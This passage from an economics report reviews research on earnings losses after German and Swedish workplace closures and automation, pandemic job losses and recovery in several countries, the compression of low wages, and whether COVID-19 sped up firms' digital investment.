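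For example, a clerk's synthetic control might give a weight of 0.6 to someone who now earns €40,000 and 0.4 to someone who earns €45,000. The clerk would have earned an estimated €42,000 without the closure. If the clerk actually earns €30,000, the loss for that year is €12,000. Hanushek and colleagues added up each worker's losses over five years and divided the total by the worker's earlier annual earnings. The average loss was 1.26 years' earnings.

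### Behind the average

The most common loss was much smaller than the average, at 0.28 years' earnings, or about three months. Some people lost several years' earnings, which raised the average. For example, if seven out of ten workers each lose 0.3 years' earnings and the other three each lose 3.5, the average is 1.26, even though nobody's loss is close to that.

The same spread appeared within single firms. When a heating and ventilation firm closed in 2000, the average loss among 30 of its workers peaked in the third year at about €18,000, or 38 per cent of their former earnings. About a third suffered sharp losses immediately, and some of those later recovered. Others soon earned as much as their synthetic controls, or more.

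Hanushek and colleagues' conclusion that most displaced workers recover quickly seems too optimistic. They divided the workers into ten equal groups by size of loss, and the six groups with the largest losses had not, on average, returned to their earlier earnings path within five years. A loss of three months' earnings may be the most common, but most workers had longer-lasting losses.

At the other end, 3,631 workers, or 23 per cent, earned more over the five years than their synthetic controls. The closure did not necessarily cause these gains. Some people would have won a promotion anyway, and a synthetic control averages several people's earnings, so it moves more smoothly than one person's. In Sweden, closures hardly changed the number of workers whose earnings rose by more than half, which suggests that few people found a much better job because they lost their old one. Hanushek and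 colleagues found that displaced workers' earnings varied more than those of comparable workers who kept their jobs, which is good evidence that losses differ widely but doesn't show that any particular person gained from the closure.

They call the quarter of workers with the smallest losses adjusters and the quarter with the largest losses casualties. Within a year, nearly 75 per cent of adjusters had full-time work, and over 60 per cent had higher wages than their synthetic controls. Among casualties, 30 to 40 per cent had no work during the first four years, and a quarter still had none in the fifth.

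Adjusters also moved faster. Over 60 per cent of them changed industry immediately after the closure, compared with 30 per cent of casualties, and about 40 per cent of adjusters changed occupation. In the long run, casualties changed occupation more often, 1.35 times on average compared with 0.85, but most never regained their former pay. The same pattern appeared when adjusters were matched with casualties from the same firm, occupation, gender and age group, in 855 pairs. Adjusters may have moved quickly because they had good offers, so the speed itself may not have helped them. Few people in either group gained a higher qualification, so formal education doesn't seem to explain the difference.

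### Who loses most

Athey and colleagues tried to predict which workers would lose most, using information available before a closure. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method, to build 2,000 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits workers into two groups, such as those over and under 50, using the split that makes the effect of job loss differ most between the groups. To predict each worker's loss, they combined trees built without data from that worker's workplace.

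They then divided the workers into tenths by predicted outcome and measured what happened to each group. A year after the closure, the tenth with the worst predictions had lost 46 per cent of their earnings and the tenth with the best had lost 5.9 per cent. Over seven years, the tenth with the worst predictions lost 1.98 years' earnings and the tenth with the best lost 0.36.

Workers with the largest predicted losses differed most from those with the smallest in age and schooling. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. Losses were also larger for workers in routine jobs, in manufacturing, in rural areas and with long service at one employer. These results support the use of age and local job density in Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity, but they don't test savings, which contributed most to the link between adaptive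 capacity and AI exposure.

The tenth of workers with the largest losses had earned less than the median before the closure, and their earnings would have grown more slowly even without it. They were also more likely to lose their jobs in the first place. Their losses came mainly from long periods without work rather than from lower-paid jobs, and few moved to find work.

Even so, age and schooling only roughly predict how much any one person loses. Athey and colleagues divided workers into 80 groups by age and schooling. In nearly every group, they could identify a quarter of workers who lost more than 30 per cent of their earnings and another quarter who lost less than 15 per cent. Among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, average losses ranged from 12 per cent in the least vulnerable tenth to 40 per cent in the most vulnerable tenth.

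Hanushek and colleagues are more sceptical that losses can be predicted. In their data, characteristics recorded before the closure, including the worker's firm and occupation, explain only 17 per cent of the variation in losses. When they applied the Swedish method to German workers, the tenth predicted to lose the most lost 47 per cent of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth with the largest actual losses lost 83 per cent. Sorting people by actual losses always produces a wider range, because those losses also reflect illness, family changes and luck.

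The two studies can both be right, because records can show which groups have much higher average losses even if they cannot reliably show which members of those groups will struggle. Athey and colleagues found that the best simple rule for targeting help, using only two characteristics, gives priority to older workers in routine occupations. A government that used only this rule would miss many people with large losses and help some who would have recovered without help.

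### How much of the loss comes from technology

People can lose pay after a layoff even if technology has not changed. In the German closures, moves to lower-paying firms explain about 40 per cent of the average fall in wages. Athey and colleagues note that Braxton and Taska (2023) put more emphasis on technology and changes of occupation.

To isolate the effect of technology, researchers need to compare displaced workers whose old occupations changed with those whose old occupations did not. Suppose displaced clerks, whose occupation now requires new software, earn 25 per cent less than clerks who kept their jobs, while displaced drivers, whose occupation has hardly changed, earn 15 per cent less than drivers who kept theirs. The ordinary cost of losing a job would then be 15 points, and the new requirements would account for the remaining 10 points of the clerks' loss. This overstates the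 effect of technology if clerks' jobs were also disappearing for another reason, such as offshoring.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, reports a similar comparison for the United States. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs used government surveys to follow more than 20,000 people in two generations. Over ten years, real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less for workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking than for people who never lost a job. They grew 5 points less than for other displaced workers, so about half of the total loss was specific to the shrinking occupations.

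Workers from these occupations also took about a month longer to find a job and tended to move into more routine work. But the split between ordinary job losses and those caused by technology is approximate, because the economists classified people by occupation and decade, not by the reason for each layoff. Someone whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to technology could still count as displaced by it.

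### Why the losses don't belong in one average

Averaging all these estimates into a single cost of automation would combine different events, people and periods.

| Study | Event | Whose losses it averages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | Occupation shrinks | Workers in the occupation, including those who kept their jobs | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years |
| Bessen and colleagues | Own firm automates | Staff with at least 3 years' service | 9% of one year's earnings, over 5 years |
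| Acemoglu and colleagues | Own firm adopts robots | Workers whose tasks robots can do | Wages 1% lower, comparing the same people |
| Hanushek and colleagues | Own firm closes | Workers who lost their jobs | 126% of one year's earnings, over 5 years |
| Athey and colleagues | Own workplace closes | Workers who lost their jobs | 24% of earnings after 1 year, 8% after 10 |

The average loss after a firm closure in Germany looks about 14 times as large as the average loss after automation in the Netherlands. But the German average covers only workers who had to leave a closing firm, while the Dutch average covers mostly workers who kept their jobs. A few of the Dutch workers could therefore have lost as much as workers did after a closure.

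A small average loss is compatible with severe harm to a few people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 8 out of 100 workers lose their jobs to automation and the rest are unaffected. The average of 13 extra days out of work per person would then mean about 160 days for each of the 8. If they later earned 20 per cent less a day, as displaced workers did after the German closures, each would lose about 1.35 years' earnings over five years. Across all 100 workers, the average loss would be 11 per cent of a year's earnings, close to the Dutch estimate. Average daily pay would fall by less than 2 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed.

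### When the usual destinations change too

After most of these events, other employers were still hiring for similar work. That may not be true if AI affects many occupations at once. Changing industry, as most workers who adjusted did, would then help much less, because employers in other industries could be cutting the same work.

Some evidence suggests that displaced workers lose more when other jobs are scarce. In Sweden, losses were larger where unemployment was high and where a closure displaced a bigger share of the local industry's workers. In Germany, average losses were slightly larger in industries facing strong import competition, which can hurt many employers at once, but many workers in those industries did as well as workers elsewhere. However, import competition left service jobs open to people from manufacturing, and AI may affect many of those jobs too.

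Studies that compare affected with unaffected workers could also understate the harm from a technology that spreads everywhere. Suppose AI reduces clerks' earnings by 6 per cent at firms that adopt it and by 4 per cent at other firms, because displaced clerks compete for the jobs there. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a loss of only 2 per cent. This problem arises in practice, since Acemoglu and colleagues found harm among workers at robot users' competitors.

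Goldman's economists found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology, and they argue that this is a reason to worry less about new graduates. Those workers recovered partly by moving into more analytical jobs, where earlier technology complemented their skills. Many of those jobs now have high AI exposure scores, so moving into them may be a less reliable way to recover, and education may protect workers less than it did in the past.

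The Swedish and German closure studies include only people who had worked for one employer for at least two or three years, and the main Dutch automation estimates have a similar limit. None of them would therefore show harm to graduates who cannot find a first job.

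## Who lost work in the pandemic, and who recovered

In March 2020, governments closed restaurants, hotels and theatres across whole countries, so a waiter who lost a job had almost nowhere else to wait tables. Official statistics were too slow to track these job losses, so economists ran their own surveys and used payroll records.

### Three countries in April 2020

For *Inequality in the impact of the coronavirus shock*, Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 13,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany between 9 and 14 April. They counted a job loss only if it had happened within the past month and the person attributed it to the pandemic.

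| Share of respondents | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their job | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| On furlough or short-time work | 25% | 36% | 34% |
| Still in work, but earned less in March than in January and February | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| Already struggling to pay their usual bills | 47% | 40% | 32% |

The first row covers everyone who had a job when the pandemic began, the second only employees, and the third only people still in work. In Adams-Prassl and colleagues' first US survey, on 24 March, 11 per cent had lost their job. That share nearly doubled in under three weeks.

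Germany also had a much smaller share of workers who went from having a job in February to working no hours in April, so its low figure does not result only from counting people on short-time work as employed.

The British figure for job losses is probably too high. *Search and reallocation in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Carrillo-Tudela, Clymo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Britain's unemployment rate never exceeded 5 per cent in 2020 or 2021. Some people who lost jobs did not count as unemployed because they stopped looking for work, and others may have returned to work within weeks. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. The US figure is closer to official data, in which employment fell by about 14 per cent between March and April. The surveys used online panels, which may attract people with less stable work, so they are a better guide to which groups lost most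 than to the number of jobs lost.

### Pay and job losses

In *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2020) used weekly data from ADP, which processes pay for about 26 million American workers, a fifth of private employment. They found that the number of people receiving pay fell by 21 per cent between mid-February and late April, and in late June was still 13 per cent below its mid-February level.

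| Group | Change from February to late April | Change from February to late June |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth (under $13.50 an hour) | −37% | −20% |
| Highest-paid fifth (over $32.45 an hour) | −10% | −4% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | −51% | −32% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −45% | −27% |
| Education | −16% | −19% |
| Construction | −14% | −4% |
| Finance and insurance | −1% | −5% |

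In early April, workers in the lowest-paid fifth were 21.5 percentage points less likely than those in the highest-paid fifth to be on their February employer's payroll. Low-paid people are more likely to work in restaurants and shops, but this explains little of the gap, which was still 19.1 points when Cajner and colleagues compared people in the same industry and size of firm. It fell to 16.5 points when they also took account of age.

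One likely reason is that people in the same industry do very different jobs. A hotel's accountant can work from home, but its cleaners can't. Cajner and colleagues did not compare people in the same occupation. Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that American graduates were 7.9 percentage points less likely than other workers to lose their jobs, but this difference disappeared once they accounted for occupation, industry, contract and the share of tasks people could do at home.

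Employers tended to cut low-paid workers' jobs and high-paid workers' wages. Between March and June 2020, about 6.8 million Americans took a cut in basic pay, including 13.4 per cent of the highest-paid fifth. The average wage of people in work still rose by nearly 6 per cent by mid-May, entirely because so many low-paid workers were no longer in work and so weren't counted. This makes average wages a poor measure of how workers were doing that year.

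### How well remote-work scores predicted job losses

Remote-work scores, such as Dingel and Neiman's, estimate which jobs people can do from home. Adams-Prassl and colleagues tested the idea behind these scores by asking workers what percentage of their tasks they could do from home. In the United States, more than 40 per cent of workers who could do none of their tasks from home had lost their jobs, compared with under 10 per cent in Germany.

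An industry's average answer accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in job loss between industries in the United States, 44 per cent in Britain and 24 per cent in Germany. For individual workers, the figures were only 10, 6 and 1 per cent.

A score can predict job losses well for industries but badly for individuals. Suppose two industries are the same size. Nobody in the first can work from home, and 40 per cent lose their jobs. Everyone in the second can work from home, and 10 per cent lose their jobs. Remote work then explains all of the difference between the industries. But it explains only 12 per cent of the variation between individuals, because most people in the first industry keep their jobs and some in the second lose theirs.

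Even among Americans in the same occupation and industry, someone who could do every task at home was 26 percentage points less likely to have lost their job than someone who could do none. The difference was 19 points in Britain and 4 in Germany. But respondents answered after the closures began, and those who had just lost a job may have been more pessimistic about whether they could have done it from home.

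In Germany, remote work did more to protect people's hours than their jobs. *My Home is My Castle* (Alipour, Fadinger and Schymik, 2020) uses administrative records and surveys to show that employees who could work from home were less likely to be put on short-time work, in which employers temporarily cut hours.

Early estimates of the share of American workers who were actually working at home ranged from 35 to 50 per cent, according to the Economics Observatory. The higher estimates are consistent with Dingel and Neiman's 37 per cent, which covers only jobs that people could do entirely from home. Job losses would also have raised the share working at home. If 37 of 100 workers are at home and 20 of the others lose their jobs, 46 per cent of those still employed are at home.

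Remote-work scores also leave out demand. Nurses could not work from home but hospitals needed them, and British supermarkets were trying to hire tens of thousands of people in March 2020. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a forecast from that April, considered both whether people could work and whether customers would still buy. It predicted that low-wage occupations would suffer most and that almost no high-wage occupation would face a serious shock. The payroll records support the first prediction, but they also show a substantial fall in employment, 10 per cent, among the highest-paid fifth.

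Demand also mattered after the closures ended. Florida, Georgia and Texas let restaurants reopen about a month before Illinois, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Washington did. Hotel and restaurant employment recovered sooner in the states that reopened early, but by late June the gap had almost closed. Even in those states, employment remained more than 20 per cent below its February level, presumably because many customers were still avoiding crowded rooms.

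### Contracts, savings and children

Temporary employees were easier to dismiss than permanent ones. Adams-Prassl and colleagues compared people with similar jobs and a similar ability to work from home, and found that permanent employees were less likely than temporary ones to lose their jobs, by 17 percentage points in Britain, 7 in the United States and 5 in Germany.

Added together, the study's estimates put the self-employed at about 12 percentage points more likely to lose their work than permanent, salaried employees with fixed hours in Britain, and 3 points more likely in the United States. They were less likely to lose it than temporary employees with neither a salary nor fixed hours. Many platform workers, such as delivery riders, are self-employed, but so are lawyers and plumbers, which makes the average a poor guide to how riders fared. Payroll data exclude most platform workers,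 and neither study gives separate figures for migrants.

Large shares of people were already struggling with bills in mid-April, including some who had kept their jobs but lost hours or pay. This suggests that many households had few savings.

Women were 6.5 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs in the United States and 4.8 points more likely in Britain. About half of each gap arose because women and men did different jobs. The gap in the payroll records was about 4 points, and industry explained less than half a point of it. In earlier recessions, men usually lost more jobs than women because construction and manufacturing shrank most.

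Childcare may explain part of the remaining gap between women and men, since schools had closed. In Britain, the gap was wider among people with more children at home, and mothers working from home spent considerably more time than fathers on childcare and lessons. But schools also closed in Germany, where Adams-Prassl and colleagues found no gender gap in job loss, although women were more likely to be on short-time work. Childcare duties may therefore have led to women losing jobs mainly where employers could easily dismiss staff.

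Cajner and colleagues found that younger Americans were more likely to leave their employer's payroll. The survey found no clear link between age and job loss in the United States or Britain, but in Germany workers in their thirties were 4.3 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs than those under 30. The payroll measure includes people who would have left anyway, as young workers often do, while the survey counts only losses that people blamed on the pandemic. The survey analysis excludes anyone who had no job when the pandemic began, so it cannot show how many school leavers failed to find work.

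### Where fewer people could work from home

Dingel and Neiman found that a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries can be done from home. Governments there also had less money to replace lost pay. Schemes that pay wages through employers cannot easily reach street vendors or cleaners paid in cash.

Bottan, Hoffmann and Vera-Cossio (2020), in *The unequal impact of the coronavirus pandemic*, surveyed 230,540 people online in 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Somebody had lost a job in 45 per cent of households, and in 71 per cent of those with the lowest incomes before the pandemic. Of the households that owned a small business, 59 per cent had closed it, at least for a time.

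The 45 per cent is not directly comparable with the American 20 per cent because it counts households instead of workers. If every worker had a 20 per cent chance of losing their job, independently of the others, 36 per cent of households with two workers and 49 per cent of those with three would report a loss. The gap between poor and better-off households is more informative, though it may partly reflect poor households having more workers. People without internet access could not respond, and they may have suffered even more.

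Brik and Obrizan (2020), in *Job market effects of COVID-19 on urban Ukrainian households*, found that women, better-educated people and residents of Kyiv were more likely to work remotely. The finding for women illustrates how the gender gap in job losses depends on which jobs women do. The results cover only towns and cities, so they exclude farm work, which people can't do from home.

Job-loss figures for poorer countries are generally less reliable than those from US payrolls. *Long COVID*, a study of household welfare in developing countries, explains that the pandemic largely halted face-to-face labour surveys, so researchers often relied on phone surveys instead. It also considers people who kept working but earned less, which is important for informal workers. A street vendor with half the usual customers still has a job but may have lost most of their income.

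### Protecting the job or the income

US unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April 2020. This might suggest that relying mainly on unemployment benefits, as the United States did, broke many more ties between workers and employers than paying firms to keep their staff, as Germany and Britain did.

However, most of the Americans who lost work in the spring expected to return to the same employer. Cajner and colleagues found that the number of people receiving pay fell by 21 per cent, but the number on employers' books fell by only about 11 per cent. Hall and Kudlyak separate unemployed people waiting to be recalled from those with no job to return to. Counting only the second group, the unemployment rate peaked at 4.9 per cent in November 2020, modest by the standards of past recessions. The headline unemployment rates therefore exaggerate how many more workers American employers let go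 permanently than employers elsewhere did.

Workers who kept a tie to their employer had more protection in some countries than in others. Among furloughed Americans in the April survey, 53 per cent had lost their health insurance. In Britain, 70 per cent of furloughed employees said their employer had offered to top up their pay. Germans on short-time work still worked about half their usual hours, so they kept using their skills.

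These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of short-time work. German law makes dismissal much harder than US law does, so German employers might have kept more people even without a subsidy. Forgivable loans may also have helped some American firms survive and recall workers.

Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues found little sign that furlough in Britain kept people in jobs that were never coming back, as some economists had feared. Moves between employers recovered to above their earlier level, and workers moved from shrinking industries to growing ones at a faster rate than in the 2007–09 recession. They conclude that furlough did more to prevent job losses than to hold back hiring or moves. But they could not observe Britain without furlough, and moves between industries might have been even faster without it.

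Generous unemployment benefits also seem to have done limited harm to hiring. Marinescu and colleagues, cited by Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues, found that the extra US payments reduced job applications by 3.6 per cent but not the number of vacancies. Because there were so few vacancies per applicant, the small fall in applications probably left few jobs unfilled.

Public support also reduced the loss of income. *COVID-19 and (gender) inequality in income* cites an estimate by Almeida and colleagues that household income in the European Union fell by 4.3 per cent in 2020, and would have fallen by about 9.3 per cent without special measures. It also cites Clark and colleagues, who found that income inequality rose in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden between January and May 2020, but that government support had reversed the increase by September.

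### Back to the old job

The early recovery in the United States consisted mostly of people returning to their old jobs. *Where have all the workers gone?* (Forsythe, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) found that temporary layoffs and recalls drove almost all of the early changes in employment. Payroll records also show that in nearly half of the businesses that closed and reopened by late June, at least 90 per cent of the staff had worked there in early February.

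Employers did not recall everyone immediately. The typical reopened business had 86 per cent of its earlier workforce, and some firms never reopened. Returning to work also didn't necessarily undo the harm of losing a job. *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* cites a 2021 Colorado study in which unemployed people reported worse physical and mental health than people in work, and the difference persisted after they found jobs. Part of the difference may have existed before the layoffs, since people in poor health are more likely to lose work.

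### Changing occupation in Britain

People who could not return, or did not want to, had to look elsewhere. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues added questions to a large British household survey to ask jobseekers which occupations and industries they were aiming for. They compared the answers with the actual moves recorded in the official labour force survey.

The pandemic affected occupations unevenly. Between late 2019 and late 2020, employment relative to its earlier trend fell by 13 per cent in skilled trades and 12 per cent in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and bar work. It rose by 10 per cent in administrative and secretarial work. The spread of these changes across occupations was more than twice as wide as in the 2007–09 recession.

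The share of jobseekers aiming for an occupation that was growing relative to total employment rose from 55 per cent in June 2020 to 71 per cent by January 2021. But people from shrinking occupations were 26 percentage points more likely than others to aim for a shrinking one, and those with little education were 12 percentage points more likely, even after taking account of where they had worked before. About 69 per cent of jobseekers without work wanted an occupation they had worked in before, compared with 56 per cent of employed jobseekers.

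The share of people who moved into a growing occupation was well below the share who wanted to, and the gap was widest for people from shrinking occupations. The two shares come from different surveys, and jobseekers tend to be too optimistic, so the gap doesn't measure how many people employers turned away. But net moves between industries rose sharply during the pandemic while net moves between occupations stayed flat, which also suggests that changing occupation was harder than changing industry.

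A hotel cleaner can become a hospital cleaner without learning much, but becoming a hospital administrator requires new skills and an employer willing to hire someone without experience. This fits the German closure study, in which the workers who recovered best changed industry more often than occupation.

Moving into a better job seems to have become easier in the United States later in the pandemic. Forsythe and colleagues found that many older workers had retired, which opened better jobs to others, and that employment had shifted somewhat away from low-skilled service work. The Bulwark's *Another Weirdness of the COVID Labor Market* quotes their finding that all groups, including people without a job, were more likely to move into professional occupations in the second year of the pandemic than before it. Employers also asked for less education and experience, which supports Modestino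 and colleagues' argument that job requirements depend partly on how many people are looking for work.

The British data on the jobs people were looking for end in January 2021, before employers became desperate for staff. That may explain much of the difference between the two countries. Even in the United States, Forsythe and colleagues found little reallocation overall, although many people had predicted that the pandemic would permanently change work.

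### Why low wages rose

The lowest-paid American workers lost the most jobs in 2020, but low wages then grew faster than high ones. NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets* (2023) summarises research by Autor, Dube and McGrew. After inflation, the wage at the 10th percentile (a tenth of workers earn less) rose by 6.4 per cent between January 2020 and September 2022, while the median wage fell by 0.7 per cent and the wage at the 90th percentile by 2.7 per cent. The current version of the paper, *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023), estimates that this narrowing offset about a third of the increase in the gap between high and low wages over the previous four decades.

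Wage gains went mainly to people who changed employers, especially young workers without a college education, who also became more likely to leave badly paid jobs. If a shortage of workers had simply raised the market wage, people who stayed in their jobs should have gained about as much. The researchers conclude that employers had previously been able to underpay staff who had few alternatives, and lost some of that power when other firms were hiring. They warn that their survey samples are small.

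*The Wage Compression that Persisted* (Dube) finds that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative wage gains by November 2025, but that their real wages hardly grew that year. Prices also rose faster for poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on food, rent and energy. *Inflation inequality meets wage compression* (Dube) corrects for this and finds that wages at the 10th percentile grew 7.1 percentage points more than those at the 90th between 2019 and 2024, compared with 8.4 points without the correction. From 2019 to 2025, the lead was smaller, at 4.8 points.

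Pay also leaves out other benefits of a job. *Unexpected Compression*, from Markus' Academy, raises the possibility that office workers gained flexible hours and remote work instead of higher wages. If so, the gap in job quality may have narrowed less than the gap in pay.

A shortage of workers could raise pay in low-wage jobs such as cooking, but the gains did not reach the occupations that earlier automation had hurt most, such as bookkeeping. Using a large survey of employers, Roh and Wilmers (2026) found in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures* that wage inequality had been falling since 2015, almost entirely because pay rose in low-wage occupations. Middle-paying occupations lost ground relative to low-paying ones, and clerical and factory jobs continued to shrink as a share of employment.

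### From lockdowns to automation

The pandemic is a poor guide to which workers technology will harm, because it mainly threatened the jobs of people who had to work in person. British administrative and secretarial employment grew in 2020, for example, even though clerical workers are among the most vulnerable to AI by Manning and Aguirre's measures.

The recovery from the pandemic is also likely to make recovery from automation look too easy. Restaurants recalled waiters because customers wanted to eat out again, but an office that has automated data entry has no reason to recall its data-entry clerks. The Swedish and German workplace closures, after which people could not return to their old jobs, are probably a better guide to those clerks' losses. Many governments also spent far more than usual to support workers in 2020, and may not do so for a technology that eliminates jobs gradually.

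The British evidence on changing occupation is more relevant. Jobseekers could see which occupations were growing, and many wanted to enter them, but people from shrinking occupations had the most trouble doing so. Displaced clerks could face the same problem, though later American evidence suggests that such moves become easier when employers are short of staff.

Short-time work would also have a different effect if the lost work were not coming back. A subsidy could slow the fall in jobs, letting more of it happen through retirements and voluntary moves instead of layoffs. But the government would be paying for hours that employers no longer needed, and young people trying to enter the occupation would still find few openings.

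## Whether the pandemic sped up digitalisation and automation

An employer has less reason to take staff back after a crisis if it bought software or a machine during the crisis that does their work. Surveys of what firms bought give mixed evidence on whether the pandemic sped up technological change in general, though many commentators concluded that it did when offices moved online within weeks in 2020. The evidence that machines replaced many workers is weak.

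### Why a crisis can push investment either way

A slump can encourage firms to reorganise, because they lose fewer sales by stopping to install new systems. Earlier recessions seem to fit this. As Conde, Filippo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological change and employment following the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic in Mexico*, Jaimovich and Siu found that routine jobs in the United States had disappeared mainly during recessions since the mid-1980s, and had not come back afterwards. Non-routine jobs fell little and recovered quickly. Hershbein and Kahn found that employers in areas hit hard by the 2007–09 recession raised their skill requirements, which also fits. The pandemic gave firms further reasons to adopt technology, because they had to replace face-to-face meetings and visits, and because machines, unlike workers, could not be infected.

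But firms in a crisis don't know whether their customers will return, which gives them a reason to wait. For example, a warehouse system might cost €100,000 and be worth €160,000 to the firm if demand recovers and €60,000 if it doesn't, with both outcomes equally likely. Buying it now brings an expected gain of €10,000. A firm that waits until it knows will buy only if demand recovers, so its expected gain is half of €60,000, or €30,000. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than €20,000.

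Uncertainty can stop a firm from buying a warehouse system but not from buying laptops. A laptop costs far less, the firm can resell it, and an accountant stuck at home may be unable to work without one.

### Two surveys of German firms

Two teams of economists surveyed German workplaces to find out which force was stronger, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

*The Pandemic Push* (Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,941 private workplaces in February 2021 about eight kinds of digital investment. Nearly two-thirds had invested in at least one during the first year of the pandemic. Hardware, such as laptops and cameras, was the most common (59 per cent of workplaces), followed by communication software such as Zoom (40 per cent) and remote access to the firm's systems (36 per cent). About three-quarters of those that invested, or half of all workplaces, gave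 the pandemic as a reason.

Gathmann and colleagues conclude that the pandemic pushed firms to digitalise. Answers to another question in their survey support a weaker version of this claim. Only 29 per cent of workplaces said that the pandemic had accelerated or expanded their use of digital technologies, while 2 per cent said it had slowed their use and the rest reported no change. At least a fifth of all workplaces therefore invested because of the pandemic but did not think it had sped up their digitalisation.

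Arntz, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, surveyed 3,003 workplaces between October 2021 and July 2022. They asked about frontier technologies, which they define as those developed since the late 2000s that control themselves and are fully integrated into a firm's central IT system. Examples include automated marketing in an office and smart robots in a factory. About a quarter of the investments in frontier office technology involved AI.

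The share of firms making their main frontier investment in office technology fell from just over 6 per cent a year before the pandemic to 3.6 per cent during it. For production technology, which the survey covered only in manufacturing, the share fell from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| | Gathmann and colleagues | Arntz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | February 2021 | October 2021 to July 2022 |
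| Workplaces | 1,941, private sector | 3,003, private and public sectors |
| What counts as an investment | Eight kinds of digital investment, including laptops and faster internet | Self-controlled systems integrated into central IT |
| Main result | Two-thirds invested within a year | Annual investment rate fell by about half |
| Earlier period for comparison | None for investment | 2016 to February 2020, and plans made in 2016 |

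Much of the disagreement comes from the surveys' different definitions. A firm that bought 20 laptops in April 2020 and postponed an automated ordering system would count as an investor in the first survey but not in the second. But the categories overlap, since some firms in the second survey named collaboration tools as frontier technology.

The second survey also has a baseline, which is needed because firms replace laptops every few years anyway. Without a figure for 2018 or 2019, two-thirds could be a rise, a fall or no change. Asking firms for their reasons helps, but a firm that gave the pandemic as its reason in 2020 might have bought the same laptops in 2021 without it.

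### Where the 1.4 lost years come from

Arntz and colleagues estimate that German firms lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of normal investment. They calculate this from the share of a firm's office equipment that counts as frontier technology.

About 25.6 per cent of firms invested before the pandemic, which raised their frontier share by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Averaged across all firms, the increase was 3.2 points (0.256 × 12.5). The period before the pandemic lasted 3.54 years on average, so the normal pace was 0.90 points a year. At that pace, firms would have added 1.91 points over the 2.11 years of the pandemic period. Their actual investments added 0.64 points, including 0.51 from investments prompted by the pandemic. The shortfall is 1.28 points after rounding, equal to about 1.4 years of investment at the normal pace.

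Firms therefore lost about two-thirds of the progress they would normally have made in those two years. The fall in the investment rate explains only part of this loss, because pandemic investments were also smaller. An investment made because of the pandemic raised a firm's frontier share by 5 points, compared with 12.5 points for one made earlier.

Extrapolating a trend is risky, but Arntz and colleagues have a second baseline, the five-year plans that several hundred of the workplaces had reported in a 2016 survey. The plans implied growth of 3.53 points before the pandemic, close to the estimated 3.20, and 2.11 points during it. Against this baseline, the shortfall is 1.48 points.

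The claim that investment rates halved is less well supported. It is based only on each firm's most important investment since 2016, so a firm that made a large investment in 2017 and a smaller one in 2020 appears only in the earlier period. When secondary investments are included, 25.6 per cent of firms invested before the pandemic and at least 10.1 per cent during it. That is about 7.2 per cent a year before the pandemic and at least 4.8 per cent a year during it, so the rate fell by at most about a third. The estimate of 1.4 years is the better measure because it includes secondary investments.

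It is also uncertain how much of the slowdown the pandemic caused. Firms that suffered more from closures, infections or falling demand did not cut their investment more than others. Arntz and colleagues take this to mean that general uncertainty affected all firms. However, the same pattern would appear if German firms had been losing interest in these technologies for some other reason.

Another German survey supports the idea that the crisis itself made some firms hold back, because it compared investment with each firm's pre-pandemic plans. *Do Recessions Slow Technology Growth?* (Elfsbacka-Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt, 2024) found that a quarter of firms cut their spending on adopting technology, by an average of 70 per cent. If all firms were the same size and the others kept to their plans, total spending would have fallen by about 18 per cent. That is much less than two-thirds,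 perhaps because the survey was not limited to frontier technologies.

### What firms bought instead

The pandemic's effect on what firms bought is clearer than its effect on how much they bought. Arntz and colleagues asked firms to name their frontier investments and sorted 2,526 office technologies by use. Tools for remote work and communication made up little more than a tenth of these investments before the pandemic, but more than half of those that firms attributed to it. Tools for data analysis, planning and product design almost disappeared from the investments attributed to the pandemic, and the shares of cloud computing and online sales fell slightly.

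Inventors seem to have moved in the same direction. Bloom and colleagues (2021), cited by Arntz and colleagues, found a surge in US patents for remote-work technologies. This shows a change in what inventors worked on, but invention overall may not have increased.

Evidence from other countries seems to give more support to a general push, but it has the same weakness as the first German survey. Barth and colleagues (2022), also cited by Arntz and colleagues, found that Norwegian firms adopted new technologies in response to COVID-19. Economics Observatory's *Firms' digital innovation in the pandemic* describes two British surveys by the London School of Economics' Centre for Economic Performance and the employers' organisation CBI. Over 60 per cent of firms had adopted new digital technologies by July 2020, and three-quarters had a year later. The closest earlier figure is 13 per cent, the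 share of firms that significantly changed how they produced goods or services in the three years to 2018. The rise from 13 to 75 per cent means little, because the earlier figure would probably exclude a firm that only bought a video-call subscription.

About 400 firms answered the second British survey, and they were larger than average. In a bigger and more representative official survey in August 2021, only 28 per cent of businesses reported adopting new technology, and another 46 per cent were not sure. Leaving out the unsure firms raises the share to 52 per cent, so the true figure depends on how many of them had adopted new technology.

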